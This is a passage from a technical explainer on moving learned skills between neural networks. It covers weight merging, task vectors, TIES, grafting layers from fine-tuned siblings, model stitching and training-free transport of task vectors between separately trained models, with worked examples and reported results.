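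The choice of weights can matter little in fine-tuning as well. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a random 1% of a language model's weights improved its reasoning as much as training all of them. The sets of weights that worked overlapped no more than chance would predict. Improving a skill by training one set of weights is therefore poor evidence that the skill is located there. The result doesn't show that 1% of the weights can reason alone, because the model still used the other 99%.

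Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. They found that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can be trained alone to about the same accuracy as the whole network. A winning ticket is a good starting point for learning, so finding one does not extract a finished skill. Winning tickets are also hard to reuse. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes attempts to transfer a ticket to a new random network by copying which weights to keep and whether each was positive or negative. With a standard ticket, this also required copying the parameters of its normalisation layers, which rescale activations. A modified method removed that requirement, but the new network still had to be trained.

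### Reusable modules from image classifiers

Software engineers have tried to make trained networks as easy to take apart as ordinary programs. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) split image classifiers into one module per class. A dog module, for example, only decides whether a picture shows a dog. To build a module, they run training images of its class through the network and remove the parts that stay inactive for all of them. They also use some images from other classes, so the module keeps what it needs to reject them.

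Splitting a classifier this way lowered its accuracy by an average of 1.77 percentage points. Combining modules from the same dataset into a new classifier raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, perhaps because the new classifier had fewer classes to confuse. When the modules came from different datasets, accuracy fell by about 7.6 points. A module from one dataset was never trained to distinguish its class from those in the other, so a dog module might classify wolves as dogs if its original training data contained no wolves. Pan and Rajan propose further training to reduce this drop in accuracy.

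Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, used learned weight masks and avoided retraining. They encouraged the modules to share as many weights as possible, which keeps a combined model small. This helps reuse but makes the modules less selective, because changing a shared weight would affect several of them.

Later methods make the network modular during training. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) reports that this lowers accuracy by only 1.13 points. Some of these methods combine modules into a model and then retrain it. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) argues that this hides how good the modules were, since retraining can repair or replace what the modules had lost. The same objection applies to Michaud and colleagues' Python model. A fair test would report accuracy before retraining and compare the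 retrained model with a randomly pruned network given the same amount of retraining.

Accuracy can also miss important differences between a module and its original network. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, therefore test inputs near the decision boundary, where the original classifier's top two classes are almost tied. To pass, the modules must nearly always agree with the original on these inputs, be smaller than it, and differ sufficiently from one another. Transformers that classify text mostly passed, while image models often failed. So an image module can do well on ordinary test pictures but disagree with the original network on borderline ones, where a new classifier built from such modules is most likely to go wrong.

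## Moving a skill between models with a common ancestor

Copying weights from one network into another is much easier if both started as the same model. Many networks share a starting model, because developers usually fine-tune a published base model (the parent) instead of training from scratch. Fine-tuning tends to change each weight only slightly, so neurons mostly keep their roles, as neuron 4,146 of layer 16 did in Gemma and MedGemma. The weights of two models with the same parent therefore still correspond position by position.

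A network with only two weights shows why a common ancestor matters. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ it multiplies by 6, and so does an unrelated network with $a = -2$ and $b = -3$. Averaging their weights gives two zeros, so the new network outputs 0 for every input. If we instead fine-tune the first network until $a$ is 2.5, it multiplies by 7.5. Averaging its weights with those of the original gives a network that multiplies by 6.75, which is between 6 and 7.5.

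### Straight lines between relatives

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, turned this into a test. They took two trained networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and measured the error of the networks on the straight line between them:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

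The *error barrier* is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are *linearly mode connected*.

In one experiment, two copies of an image classifier trained on the same data in different random orders. When the copies separated at the very start of training, blending their weights usually produced networks as bad as guessing, even though both copies had the same random starting weights. When they separated after 3% of training (20% for one larger network), the blended networks were about as accurate as the copies themselves. The common ancestor therefore needs some training before the copies separate, or blending their weights will lose accuracy.

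Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no performance barrier on the straight line between the weights of two image networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but clear barriers between two trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks' weights were also much closer together, at a distance of 178 on clip art, compared with 822 for the networks trained from scratch. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists linear mode connectivity, the absence of such a barrier, among the main explanations of why combining weights works.

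A common ancestor does not guarantee that a skill will transfer. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from one parent can end up in a small number of separate low-error regions, or basins. Model size seems to help. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that when language models' weights were moved in random directions, benchmark scores stayed almost the same up to a certain distance, then collapsed. This safe region was wider in larger models, which may be why a small fine-tuning change often leaves older abilities intact.

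### Adding and subtracting skills

If models with a common ancestor share a loss basin, the simplest way to move a skill from one to another is to add the weight change that produced it to the other model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues called this change a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). The procedure has three steps.

1. *Subtract.* Take the parent's weights $\theta_0$ away from the fine-tuned weights: $\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$.
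2. *Scale.* Multiply by a number $\lambda$, chosen by trying several values on held-out examples.
3. *Add.* Put the result into the parent or a sibling. For two skills in the parent, $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_A + \tau_B)$.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* tested adding task vectors, the weight changes produced by fine-tuning, to a shared pretrained model. It used eight image tasks, including reading digits and recognising traffic signs. Models with two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned for each task separately, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%.

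Subtracting a task vector from a model weakens the corresponding skill. In the largest image model, this lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on fluency. A random vector of the same size left toxicity unchanged, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

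Task vectors for different tasks were found to be nearly perpendicular, which limits interference but doesn't rule it out. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) identifies the crucial property as weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. This is nearly the opposite of Chindemi and Grewe's weight entanglement, but it concerns directions in weight space rather than sets of weights. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes a related pattern inside the network, where the activations of a model with two task vectors are roughly the sum of the activations of two models with one vector each.

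A doctoral thesis by Crisostomi (2026), *Model Merging*, offers an explanation based on gradients. Suppose fine-tuning consists of a single step on the whole dataset. Then each task vector is exactly $-\eta$ times the gradient of its own loss, and

$$\tau_A + \tau_B = -\eta\,\nabla\big(L_A + L_B\big)(\theta_0)$$

If each model has trained for only one step, adding the vectors is the same as taking one step of training on both tasks together. After many steps, the sum only approximates joint training, because each model computes its gradients at different weights.

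### Adapters as portable changes

A full task vector is as large as the model. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a much smaller version. Training leaves the parent's matrix $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices whose product is the change:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ might have 8 columns and $A$ 8 rows. The adapter then has about 66,000 numbers for this matrix, instead of the 16.8 million in $W$. If $B$ had one column and $A$ one row, the change would be a rank-one component like the Paris matrix. An engineer can publish the adapter as a separate file, and anyone with the same parent model can add or remove it.

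Crisostomi found that ordinary task vectors also have a low-rank structure, which suggests that adapters needn't leave out much. To combine two adapters, one has to add the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$. Adding the thin matrices before multiplying gives $(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)$, which also contains the untrained terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$.

### Two changes that conflict

Suppose a parent model has three weights and outputs the weighted sum of its three inputs. Skill A requires the output for (1, 1, 0) to rise by 6, and skill B requires the output for (0, 1, 1) to fall by 4. Two engineers fine-tune separate copies, one for each skill. Both skills use the second weight, and each copy also picks up a useless change of 0.2.

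| Change added to the parent | Weights | Output for A (target +6) | Output for B (target −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | (3, 3, 0.2) | +6 | +3.2 |
| Task vector B | (0.2, −2, −2) | −1.8 | −4 |
| Sum | (3.2, 1, −1.8) | +4.2 | −0.8 |
| Average | (1.6, 0.5, −0.9) | +2.1 | −0.4 |
| TIES | (3, 3, −2) | +6 | +1 |

The sum keeps 70% of skill A and 20% of skill B. The average halves both again.

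The last row uses TIES-Merging (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), which was designed for such conflicts. According to *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), it addresses both the noise that fine-tuning leaves in many weights and cases where models change the same weight in opposite directions. TIES first trims each task vector to its largest changes, which here removes both 0.2s. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total, which is positive for the second weight (+3 against −2). Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros. Without trimming, the first weight would have changed by the average of 3 and 0.2.

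In this example, TIES restores skill A completely but moves the output for B in the wrong direction. When the skills conflict over a weight, TIES keeps one skill's change and discards the other's, so a skill is preserved only if enough of the changes it needs are kept. Yet a change of (6, 0, −4) would satisfy both skills exactly. Training on both tasks together could find such a change, but neither task vector contains information about how the other skill could work without changing the second weight.

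TIES often improves on plain addition but falls short of joint training. For one large image model, Yadav and colleagues report average accuracies of 79.6% for averaging, 84.5% for task arithmetic, 86.0% for TIES and 93.5% for joint training. They also found that keeping only the largest 20% of the changes hardly affected an individual specialist's performance. However, sign conflicts remained after this trimming and became more common with each model they added.

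### Merging many models

Merging means combining several fine-tuned models into one set of weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine fields, such as algebra, chemistry and code. Their parents had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The average loss followed a simple formula, where $N$ is the size of the parent and $k$ the number of specialists:

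$$L(N,k) = L_\infty(N) + \frac{A(N)}{k+b}$$

If we ignore the small offset $b$, merging five specialists instead of one gives 80% of the possible improvement, and merging nine gives 89%. Larger parent models had a lower floor, $L_\infty$, and needed fewer specialists to get near it. The merging methods also differed less when the parent models were larger.

The explanation for the formula shows a limit of merging. With equal weighting, the combined change is the average of the $k$ task vectors, and its variance falls as $1/k$. As $k$ grows, the merged model approaches the parent plus the mean task vector. It therefore keeps what the specialists' changes have in common, while the part unique to each one shrinks. The loss is averaged over fields, so it can fall even if the merged model is worse at algebra than the algebra specialist.

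Those specialists came from one laboratory with one training recipe. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) compared six merging methods on 16 benchmarks, using twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four language models. Plain task arithmetic was the most reliable, and with all twelve versions it scored about one point above the parent on average. TIES gained 0.1 points, though the researchers had scaled its changes to a tenth of their size after tuning. Two newer methods, which rearrange the main directions of the task vectors, got worse as models were added and ended 2.4 and 5.4 points below the parent. They also moved the weights much further from the parent's.

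The input models may be part of the problem. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned models beat their parent on these benchmarks, so many had little general ability to contribute. The merged models did better than most of the models they were made from, which suggests that averaging cancelled some of the damage from fine-tuning, a useful effect but a different one from collecting twelve skills in one model.

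### A skill in 0.01% of the weights

Merging adds whole task vectors, but a skill may need only a small part of one. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, searched for the smallest set of fine-tuned weights that would give the parent the new skill. They used a mask $\gamma$, with a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to leave at the parent's value:

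$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_0 + \gamma \odot (\theta_A - \theta_0)$$

In RoBERTa, an older language model, copying about 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) from a fine-tuned model into the original recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The share of the improvement recovered is smaller, because guessing already gets half of the answers right on a task with two options. The mask that selects which weights to copy is learned, so, as with other learned masks, it may also have supplied some of the skill.

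When one model learned eight tasks together, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, and a graft helped only its own task and similar ones, which is good evidence that the grafts were selective. But whether small masks existed depended on the training method. They existed after fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, but not after fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a very common optimiser, unless the researchers added a penalty on changes to the weights. As with Michaud and colleagues' pruned networks, training had to favour concentrating the skill in a small part of the network.

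### Grafting a block of layers

The most thorough recent test, *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026), moved whole blocks of layers between much larger models. It used six sets of related models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 14 billion weights per model. Each set had a base model, a sibling trained to follow instructions (the host) and a sibling trained to reason at length (the donor).

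1. Run the base model and the donor on the same 87 maths problems, recording activations at 11 places in every layer.
2. Within each model, measure how similar the activations at each place are to those at every other place.
3. Summarise each place's similarities as a single coordinate, using a technique from brain imaging, and average the coordinates within each layer.
4. Select a run of neighbouring layers whose coordinates differ most between the two models.

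The blocks covered 15 to 35% of the layers. They were not simply the layers whose weights had changed most, since the two measures were almost uncorrelated. The researchers then copied all the weights in the block from the donor into the host, with no further training. If $m$ is 1 inside the block and 0 outside it, the new model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + (1-m)\odot\tau_{\text{host}} + m\odot\tau_{\text{donor}}$$

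So the host also loses its own fine-tuning inside the block, which it would keep if the researchers had added a task vector.

Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, 4.2 on the 2024 AIME (a difficult American school competition) and 5.1 on the 2025 AIME. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 0.8 to 5.6, 1.8 to 6.6 and 1.2 to 9.1, respectively. Blocks of the same width that didn't overlap the chosen one lowered accuracy on average. Hosts with the chosen block still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for non-overlapping blocks, and solved 18.1% of those they had previously failed, compared with 10.0%.

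The researchers had used the 87 problems to help choose the block, so they also ran each model once on 413 others from the same collection. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Model set | Host | Host with graft | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 50.1 | 53.8 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 83.5 | 85.5 | 93.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.4 | 82.6 | 93.7 |
| Ministral 3B | 85.5 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 89.6 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
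| Ministral 14B | 92.0 | 91.0 | 90.6 |

The graft helped five of the six hosts, though the gain in Ministral 8B was only three problems. In the Llama and Qwen families, where the donor was far better than the host, the graft closed only 10 to 21% of the gap. In the Ministral family, all three grafted hosts did better than their donors, though two already had before the graft. All three also improved on AIME problems that neither the host nor the donor had solved, so the gains can't be a simple copy of the donor's ability.

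Grafted models wrote longer solutions, and the extra length alone might have explained their gains. Lee and colleagues tested this by making five of the ungrafted hosts continue with the word "Wait" whenever they stopped early. On the AIME tests, the graft did better than forced continuation in four of the five hosts. On the easier problems, a moderate amount of forced continuation did better than the graft in two hosts, so length may explain part of the gain on those problems.

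Grafting produced no clear gain in factual recall. Five donors beat their hosts by 7.6 to 21.8 points on trivia questions, but grafting changed the hosts' scores by only −5.0 to +2.8 points. The block may carry mathematical reasoning but not facts, or the test may have been too small to show a gain. If grafting had transferred the same small share of the factual advantage as it did of the mathematical one, scores would have risen by only one to five points, which is hard to detect with 500 questions.

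Copying six of a medical model's 32 layers into its instruction-tuned parent raised the parent's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. The medical model's score did not fall when the researchers replaced those six layers with the parent's, presumably because its other layers had learned much of the same thing.

### Checking a transfer

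An average score can hide the loss of old abilities. In one test, Lee and colleagues grafted eight reasoning layers into the medical model, and its medical score stayed the same because 134 answers changed from wrong to right and 134 from right to wrong. Anyone checking a transfer should therefore compare individual answers before and after, on the old skills as well as the new one.

The graft also has to be tested on the host that will be used. On the 2024 AIME, it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points in Llama 8B and 0.6 points in Ministral 14B, although the average over six hosts rose. A better donor does not always produce a larger gain. With blocks taken from successive stages of one model's reasoning training, the gain on the 87 problems reached 14.6 points at 20,000 steps but was only 8.0 points with the finished donor, possibly because the block had come to rely on changes in other layers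 that the graft did not include.

Two comparisons help show whether the choice of weights matters. The first is with a graft of the same size from elsewhere in the donor, or with a random vector of the same length as the task vector. The second is with the unmodified parent, which Hitit and colleagues found surprisingly hard to beat. When adding several skills, it makes sense to add them one at a time and retest the earlier ones, since each new task vector can conflict with all those before it.

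### A change that needs its parent

Panigrahi and colleagues also tried keeping a set of fine-tuned weights and setting all the others to zero instead of to the parent's values. Even when they kept 90% of the weights, the model could not do the task without retraining. The 8,500 weights had been enough only because the parent could already process language and needed a small adjustment.

The two-weight network shows the same dependence. Fine-tuning raised $a$ from 2 to 2.5, so the task vector is (0.5, 0). Used alone as a network's weights, this vector multiplies every input by zero. Adding it to the original network raises the multiplier from 6 to 7.5. The unrelated network with weights −2 and −3 also multiplies by 6, but adding the vector changes its weights to −1.5 and −3, which lowers the multiplier to 4.5.

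Engineers therefore move a difference in weights from the parent model, and the sibling that receives it already has most of what the skill relies on. These transfers pass the portability test only between models with a common ancestor. To use a task vector in an unrelated model, someone would first have to translate it into that model's internal representations.

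## Moving a skill between separately trained models

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still be unable to exchange a single neuron. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1) + 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$$

In one network, neuron 1 responds to $x_1$ and has an output weight of 2, while neuron 2 responds to $x_2$ and has an output weight of 3. A second network with the same two neurons in the opposite order gives the same output for every input, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter.

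If an engineer copies neuron 1's input weights into neuron 1 of the twin, both of the twin's neurons respond to $x_1$. The twin then computes $5\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$, and $x_2$ no longer has any effect. Averaging the two networks also fails, because every input weight becomes 0.5 and every output weight becomes 2.5, which gives $2.5\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$.

| Input | Either original | Twin after copying | Average |
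|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (2, −2) | 4 | 10 | 0 |

Copying and averaging both work perfectly if the engineer first puts the twin's neurons back in the original order. With real networks, a mapping like this between neurons is hard to find and may be only approximate.

### Reordering and rotating

The twin is a small case of the neuron reordering described earlier. With a permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the entries of a vector, the new weights are

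$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b_1' = Pb_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^\top$$

This works because ReLU acts on each entry separately, so reordering the entries before or after ReLU gives the same result, and $P^\top$ then undoes $P$.

Rotating the hidden layer would not work, because rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. A quarter turn takes (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which ReLU changes to (0, 1). Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and the quarter turn then gives (−1, 1). We can rotate the residual stream because ReLU never acts on it directly. Before each layer takes its input from the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector according to its length, which a rotation doesn't change.

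An attention head's weights can change in even more ways without changing what the head does. How strongly a head attends to each position depends on the product of two matrices, one for queries and one for keys, and many pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 2 × 3 and 4 × 1.5 both equal 6. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists the main changes that leave a transformer's function the same.

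| Part of the transformer | Allowed change |
|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Any reordering |
| Attention heads in a layer | Any reordering |
| Residual stream | One rotation, the same in every layer |
| Query and key matrices of a head | Any invertible matrix in one, cancelled in the other |
| Value and output matrices of a head | Any invertible matrix in one, cancelled in the other |

Some designs allow less. For example, a common way of encoding token positions restricts the changes to queries and keys.

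### Matching neurons before averaging

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tried to undo the reordering in separately trained networks. Trying every order is out of the question, since a standard image network called ResNet50 has about $10^{55109}$ of them. They compared three ways to match neurons:

1. *By activations.* Run both networks on the same inputs and pair the neurons that respond most alike.
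2. *By weights.* Pair neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights. Finding the best matching is intractable in networks with more than two layers, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time. It needs no data and takes seconds to minutes.
3. *By training.* Search for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest error. This worked best but took far more computation.

After being matched by weights, two wide image networks trained on CIFAR-10 had no error barrier between them, so blends of the two worked about as well as the originals. Narrower networks still had a barrier. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

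Most of these tests blended two networks that had learned the same task, so a low barrier shows that their weights are compatible but not that either network gained a skill. A more relevant experiment divided CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, between two networks. One trained on 20% of the images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second trained on the remaining images. The matched average had a lower loss on the combined data than either network, but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than a network trained on all the data.

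Reordering alone is not enough to align separately trained transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained two small GPT-2-type language models from scratch. Averaging their weights directly produced a loss barrier of 4.35. Reordering lowered the barrier to 1.58, and also rotating the residual stream lowered it to 0.41. At 0.41, the blended model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than the original models do. The researchers learned the rotation by training on the blended model's loss, for about 5% as long as the original training.

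Li and Shen extended this to larger models by adding the changes inside attention heads and transforming both models instead of only one. For two separately trained versions of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, this lowered the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23. The right token went from about 100 times less likely to 21% less likely. Matching by weights alone did not lower the barrier (4.75). The barrier stayed low for Pythia with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size, so size alone does not determine whether the method works. The two models must also have compatible architectures, dimensions and tokens.

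*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) avoids part of the search. Different pairs of query and key matrices in an attention head can have the same product, so the method merges the products and then splits the result into two matrices.

### Joining half of one network to half of another

Model stitching leaves the weights of both networks unchanged. It runs the early layers of a source model $A$, translates the activations with a small trained layer $S$, and passes them to the later layers of a target model $B$:

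$$\text{output} = B_{\text{late}}\big(S(A_{\text{early}}(x))\big)$$

If a simple $S$ is enough, the two models must represent inputs in similar ways, at least in the respects that matter to the later layers. Early studies joined small networks trained on the same pictures. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined large image models with different training data and goals: DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP 2, trained on images with text.

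They first trained $S$ to reproduce the target's activations at the join. The activations matched very closely there but were much further from the target's at the end of the stitched network, especially when the join came early. Later layers can amplify small errors. An error that doubles in each of ten layers grows about a thousandfold.

Training $S$ only on the final task also worked badly when the models were joined at early layers. With DINOv2's first two layers feeding the rest of SigLIP 2, accuracy on a set of satellite images was 25.1%. The two models alone, with a simple classifier on top, scored 46.7% and 53.5%. Mai and colleagues got better results by training $S$ to match the target's *final* activations, then training it on the task. This gave 51.7% when the models were joined at layer 2 and 71.8% at layer 22.

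The last score is higher than either model's own, but $S$ was trained on the satellite images, so the improvement could have come from $S$ alone. To test this, the researchers inserted the same kind of layer into each model separately and trained it in the same way. The stitched models still did better, which is good evidence that they combined something from both.

Successful stitching is weaker evidence that the two models share concepts. Mai and colleagues cite a critique that it may largely reflect how models group their inputs. For example, one model might recognise boats by their shape and another by the water around them. A stitching layer could map the first model's cluster of boat pictures to activations that the second model's later layers classify as boats, so the result would be right even though the models use different evidence. A stitching layer trained on the task can also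 produce activations that the target model would never produce by itself.

### Translating directions between language models

The same kind of map can translate single directions between models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps with an added offset between the residual streams of small and large models from the same family. They trained one map in each direction and penalised the pair when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original. When one model began the computation and the other finished it, the loss was 8 to 39% higher than the second model's normal loss. GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium performed about as well as GPT-2 small alone.

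These maps can transfer a sparse autoencoder, the tool that finds features in activations. Let $P_\downarrow$ translate the large model's activations into the small model's space, and $P_\uparrow$ translate them back. Apart from offsets, the new autoencoder's matrices are

$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}' = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}$$

The transferred autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the large model, partly because it can only represent as many dimensions as the small model has. But in a pair of Pythia models, training it further reached the same high quality as training one from scratch, with 30 to 50% less computation.

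Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that change its behaviour when strengthened. They took the average difference between activations for English text and its translation into another language, and used it to make a model answer in that language. Vectors transferred from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to one with 9 billion worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between. An average success rate would therefore be a poor guide to whether another vector would transfer.

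Transferring a direction between models can also transfer the donor model's weaknesses. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) summarised how 30 worked examples in a prompt change a language model's activations, so that the model could do the task without the examples. They call this summary a task vector too, but it changes activations, not weights. Transferring it from a Qwen model with 72 billion weights to one with 7 billion raised average accuracy on eight classification tasks from 73.6% to 80.0%, the same as the larger model's own score with this method. But accuracy fell by 13.2 points on one of the tasks, sorting questions by type. The larger model was also worse than the smaller one at learning that task from examples.

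### Transporting a task vector

A steering vector has to be added each time the model runs. An engineer could instead change the weights permanently by translating a task vector, the weight change that fine-tuning produces, from one model to another. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called THESEUS.

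It begins by running both pretrained models on the same inputs. For one layer, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be what the source and target models feed into the layer, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ what comes out. THESEUS looks for a matrix $T_{\text{in}}$ that turns one model's inputs into the other's:

$$\min_{T_{\text{in}}} \sum \lVert T_{\text{in}}x_A - x_B \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad T_{\text{in}}^\top T_{\text{in}} = I$$

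The condition means that $T_{\text{in}}$ preserves lengths and angles. If the models have the same width, it is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If the target is wider, $T_{\text{in}}$ places the source's space inside the target's. To find the exact solution without training, one adds up the products $x_Bx_A^\top$, factors the total as $USV^\top$ (a singular value decomposition), and takes $T_{\text{in}} = UV^\top$. A second matrix, $T_{\text{out}}$, comes from the outputs in the same way.

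The source's task vector $\tau_A$ changes the layer's output by $\tau_A x_A$. THESEUS describes this change by its dot products with the layer's original outputs, and asks for an update $\tau_B$ that gives the same numbers in the target. For any two inputs $i$ and $j$,

$$y_A^{(j)} \cdot \tau_A x_A^{(i)} = y_B^{(j)} \cdot \tau_B x_B^{(i)}$$

If the translations are accurate, we can replace $x_B$ with $T_{\text{in}}x_A$ and $y_B$ with $T_{\text{out}}y_A$. The right side becomes $y_A^{(j)} \cdot T_{\text{out}}^\top \tau_B T_{\text{in}}\, x_A^{(i)}$, so both sides agree if $T_{\text{out}}^\top \tau_B T_{\text{in}} = \tau_A$. The following update meets this condition, because $T^\top T = I$ for both matrices:

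$$\tau_B = T_{\text{out}}\,\tau_A\,T_{\text{in}}^\top$$

From right to left, the formula translates the target's activation into the source's coordinates, applies the update there and translates the result back.

Suppose the source layer has a single input and a single output, and fine-tuning raised its one weight by 0.5. The target has two of each and represents the same property along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The transported update is

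$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix} 0.5 \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.24\\0.24&0.32\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (0.6, 0.8), this adds (0.3, 0.4), half of the input, as it should. It adds nothing to the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6). Padding the original update with zeros would instead put 0.5 in the top left corner. That would add (0.3, 0) to the first input, which is the wrong direction, and (0.4, 0) to the second, which should not change.

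### Gains from one or two batches of images

Rinaldi and colleagues transported updates for eight image tasks, including recognising digits and traffic signs, from one CLIP image model to a wider one trained on different data. The table shows how much each change improved the wider model's average accuracy, which started at 58.8%. A batch is 32 images.

| Change to the wider model | Gain in percentage points |
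|---|---|
| Fine-tuning it on the tasks | +31.6 |
| Source update padded with zeros | −0.3 |
| Random update, transported using one batch | +0.4 |
| Source update, transported using one batch | +5.8 |
| Source update, transported using two batches | +7.8 |
| Source update, transported using 50 batches | +10.7 |

The random update shows that the gain comes from what the source model learned, not from the transport step. THESEUS recovers about a quarter of what fine-tuning achieves with two batches, and about a third with 50. It needs no training, but the researchers did use labelled images to choose how strongly to apply each update.

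Models with matching widths still needed translation. Between two models with the same architecture but different training data, adding the task vector directly gained only 0.3 points, and a method based on reordering gained 1.1. THESEUS gained 11.1 with one example per class. It also gained 6.6 points when the target had twice as many layers as the source, even with a crude way of pairing layers.

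In a language test, researchers moved updates from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large and trained only a simple classifier on top. With 20 batches of training data, average accuracy on five tasks was 57.9% without the update and 79.9% with it. With 100 batches, it was 81.9% and 85.8%. Both versions learned from the same labelled examples, so this is a good test of whether moving a skill reduces the training needed. The update helped more when there were fewer examples.

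### Translating gradients as well

THESEUS fits both of its translations to activations. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, published in May, argue that this is the wrong choice for the output side. A task vector, like any change made by plain gradient descent, is a sum of outer products. If $x_t$ is the layer's input at step $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the sum is

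$$\tau_A = -\sum_t \eta_t\, g_t x_t^\top$$

One side of the task vector is therefore made of activations and the other of gradients. The BiCo method uses the same transport formula but fits $T_{\text{out}}$ to gradients, which indicate how changing a layer's output would improve performance on the task. It takes one forward and one backward pass through each model on a small set of examples.

With the same pair of image models and 100 images, BiCo gained 18.9 points, just over half of the 35.2 points from fine-tuning. When Son and colleagues ran THESEUS, it gained 3.8 points, less than half of what Rinaldi and colleagues had reported for a similar number of images, possibly because Rinaldi and colleagues tuned the strength of each update and Son and colleagues did not. BiCo's gain is still about twice the one Rinaldi and colleagues reported for THESEUS.

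In a test between two models of the same width, the target model scored 62.2% before any transfer. With 100 images, translating only the input side lowered the score to 61.2%, translating only the output side raised it to 70.5%, and translating both raised it to 79.7%. The method is less reliable with very few examples. With 10 images, BiCo lowered the wider model's accuracy on one satellite-image task from 42.5% to 39.7%, although its average over all eight tasks rose.

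These results count against the claim that a network can acquire another network's knowledge only by relearning it. The source and target models were trained separately, and the targets gained much of the skill from a translated weight change. But the targets could already do most of these tasks to some extent. Transferring a single fact that the targets had never learned would be a harder test.

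### Whether separate models learn the same thing

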